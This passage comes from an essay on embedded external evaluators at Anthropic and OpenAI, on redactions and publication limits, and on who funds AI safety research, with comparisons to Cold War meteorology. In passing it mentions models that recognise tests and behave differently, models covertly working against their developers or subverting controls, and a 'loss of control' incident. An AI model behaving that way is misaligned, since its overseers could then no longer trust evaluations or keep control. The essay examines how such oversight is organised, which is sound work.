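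Until then, outsiders had mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A lab may also use a model internally for months before selling it. Much depends on the lab's own monitoring, which nobody can inspect by testing the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

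Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the terms. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, though customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

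OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Lab | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from its models and practices | Employee-like access; Anthropic may redact |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
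| Accenture | Anthropic | Model behaviour and resistance to attack | Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls on them | Six staff for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Two separate assessments |
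| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish |

The details about OpenAI come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

This is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR story, adds that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied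 that there are no standards for such work yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilots may well satisfy the White House accord but not Altman's earlier pledge. He also welcomes them, since nobody forced OpenAI to choose credible partners. Both judgements seem fair, because access to source code, training data and unfinished models is much more than outsiders used to get but still some way short of what an employee sees.

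### What the labs let others publish

METR's work at Anthropic has already tested how much an evaluator may say. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR staff studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI.

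METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it and worsen the risks METR worries about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he also said the study began well before the September pledge and is separate from it.

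McCandlish's reason is serious, but a company that only wanted to protect trade secrets would give the same one, and an outside reader can't tell which motive is the real one. Still, the redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

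Talks over the right to publish were tense. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open. The same month, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account, and the public cannot determine who is right. If staff do hold back, evaluators will miss problems that nobody thought to document.

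None of this shows that the labs changed what evaluators study. As with the meteorologists, the way to check is to look at what the evaluators planned before they got access. In a November 2025 report, ten months before the pledges, METR proposed working with the companies to regularly assess the risk of losing control of frontier AI systems. Apollo had studied how models might covertly work against their developers before it agreed to do so inside OpenAI. This suggests that both groups took their own questions into the labs. The labs' influence is easier to see in the scope of each pilot and in what gets published.

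### Yang's lessons from early forecasting

Yang draws lessons for AI from the early history of computer weather forecasting. He wants governments to use AI to speed up science, but doesn't discuss who should pay for safety research. He attributes national success in forecasting to computing power, capable institutions and talented people, and notes that the date of a country's first dedicated forecasting computer closely matches the start of its daily forecasts. In his tables, both happened in the same year in Sweden (1954), the United States (1955), Japan (1959) and Canada (1963).

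Britain is the exception, with a computer in 1959 but no daily forecasts until 1965. Five countries is a small sample, and some of the match is inevitable, because daily forecasting requires a computer that is available every day. Even so, Britain's six-year gap supports Yang's other point, that an institution must also want to use what it buys.

Yang notes that in the 1950s universities and government agencies built or bought the leading computers, and the American weather service was one of IBM's first customers for them. He contrasts this with today, when private companies own a growing share of the largest clusters for training AI and employ many leading researchers. He thinks Google DeepMind, not any weather service, probably leads the world in AI weather models.

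His argument applies fairly strongly to safety research. The three weather services could share an IBM 701 and run any model they liked on it. Up to £5 million in cloud credits shared among 60 projects gives each an average of at most about £83,000, which is enough to study small models or query large ones but far too little to train a frontier model.

### Set against military meteorology

The comparison from here on is this reference's own.

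In 1955, meteorologists could apply to several federal funders. AI safety researchers also have many funders, but 16 of them share one fund, application process and advisory board. Pooling reduces paperwork for everyone, but it removes the second chance that separate funders give a rejected proposal. Philanthropies and other grant programmes still offer that chance, so their independence from the labs is worth protecting.

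Some of the people who choose the projects also have an interest in them, as was true when a UCLA professor led the panel that advised the Air Force on geophysics while UCLA held Air Force contracts. Two of the seven members of the Alignment Project's board have links to labs. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon sat on OpenAI's board when the fund launched, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. The other five include Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The subjects range from mathematics and economics to cognitive science and do not appear to have been chosen to suit two companies.

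Borrowed equipment partly determined what meteorologists could observe. Horace Byers's aircraft flew well below the top of a typical thunderstorm. Researchers who query a released model can similarly observe its behaviour but not the training that produced it. Evaluators embedded in a lab can see more, but unlike Byers, who kept his data after the aircraft went back, they presumably leave most of the evidence behind when they go.

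The AI pilots are also much shorter. Transluce's lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, while the Air Force's weather radar group kept most of its first members for three decades. Short pilots make sense while both sides are working out the rules, and OpenAI plans longer ones. The evaluators may still not have enough people. If the six METR people at Anthropic all come from METR's technical staff of 25, one company already occupies about a quarter of that staff.

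AI evaluators can be more open about what is kept secret than Lester Machta could when he disputed the AEC's fallout estimates, because he was not free to mention the classified data. METR can tell readers that Anthropic has removed something and whether METR's findings depend on it. Apollo may also explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. Disclosing that information was withheld does less harm than hiding the fact, but either way the public has to take a conclusion on trust.

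A patron's priorities can change quickly. In February 2026 the British government announced that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. According to the project's page, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. After the Mansfield Amendment, the NSF was large enough to take over some of the military's projects, but the Alignment Project is too small to do the same for the labs' research. If Anthropic halved its planned $200 million a year, the annual shortfall would be nearly three times the fund's first round.

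### Paying to study one's own hazard

The Air Force wanted accurate forecasts because its crews relied on them when flying. An AI lab that pays for safety research is more like the Atomic Energy Commission, which studied fallout from its own tests, because the lab is looking for what might be wrong with something it sells. A defence agency that funds research on AI models an enemy might trick is more like the Air Force, since it expects to depend on such models itself.

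AI labs have some incentive to find faults in their models, because they use the models themselves and failures hurt them. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's reports came out, and investors dislike such surprises. Labs also learn quickly about faults that their staff and customers meet every day.

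This interest in safety is real, but it covers only the harm that comes back to the lab. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and removes a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the lab $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. The lab expects to save

$$0.01 \times \$500\ \text{million} = \$5\ \text{million}$$

and has no financial reason to pay for the safeguard. Society as a whole would save $55 million. Lawsuits and regulation move some of the outside cost onto the lab, which is one reason to expect them to affect safety budgets more than promises do. Daily use doesn't help much either with rare accidents, or with a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

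The labs' other answer is that nobody else can do the work, because only they have the unfinished models, the training data and the records of how the models behave inside the company. McCandlish made this point when he wrote that most research happens within the frontier labs. The point is true, but it supports letting evaluators in more than it supports letting the lab choose them. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially, yet it pays Accenture for its work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing this kind of commercial tie.

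Unlike the AEC, which had a legal monopoly on American nuclear weapons development, AI labs have competitors, and a lab that hides a danger may lose customers to one that doesn't. But competition can also lead labs to withhold information, and Anthropic gives it as the reason for its redactions. Like the AEC, which paid for much of the evidence against its own position, Anthropic has invited METR in and let it publish its disagreements.

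Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. A contract can specify access and resources, but the weight given to findings will be visible only when an evaluator reports something that would delay a valuable model. The AEC's fallout figure was abandoned after a second agency made its own measurements. METR and the British institute are not funded by the labs they test, but they still need a lab's permission to see an unreleased model.
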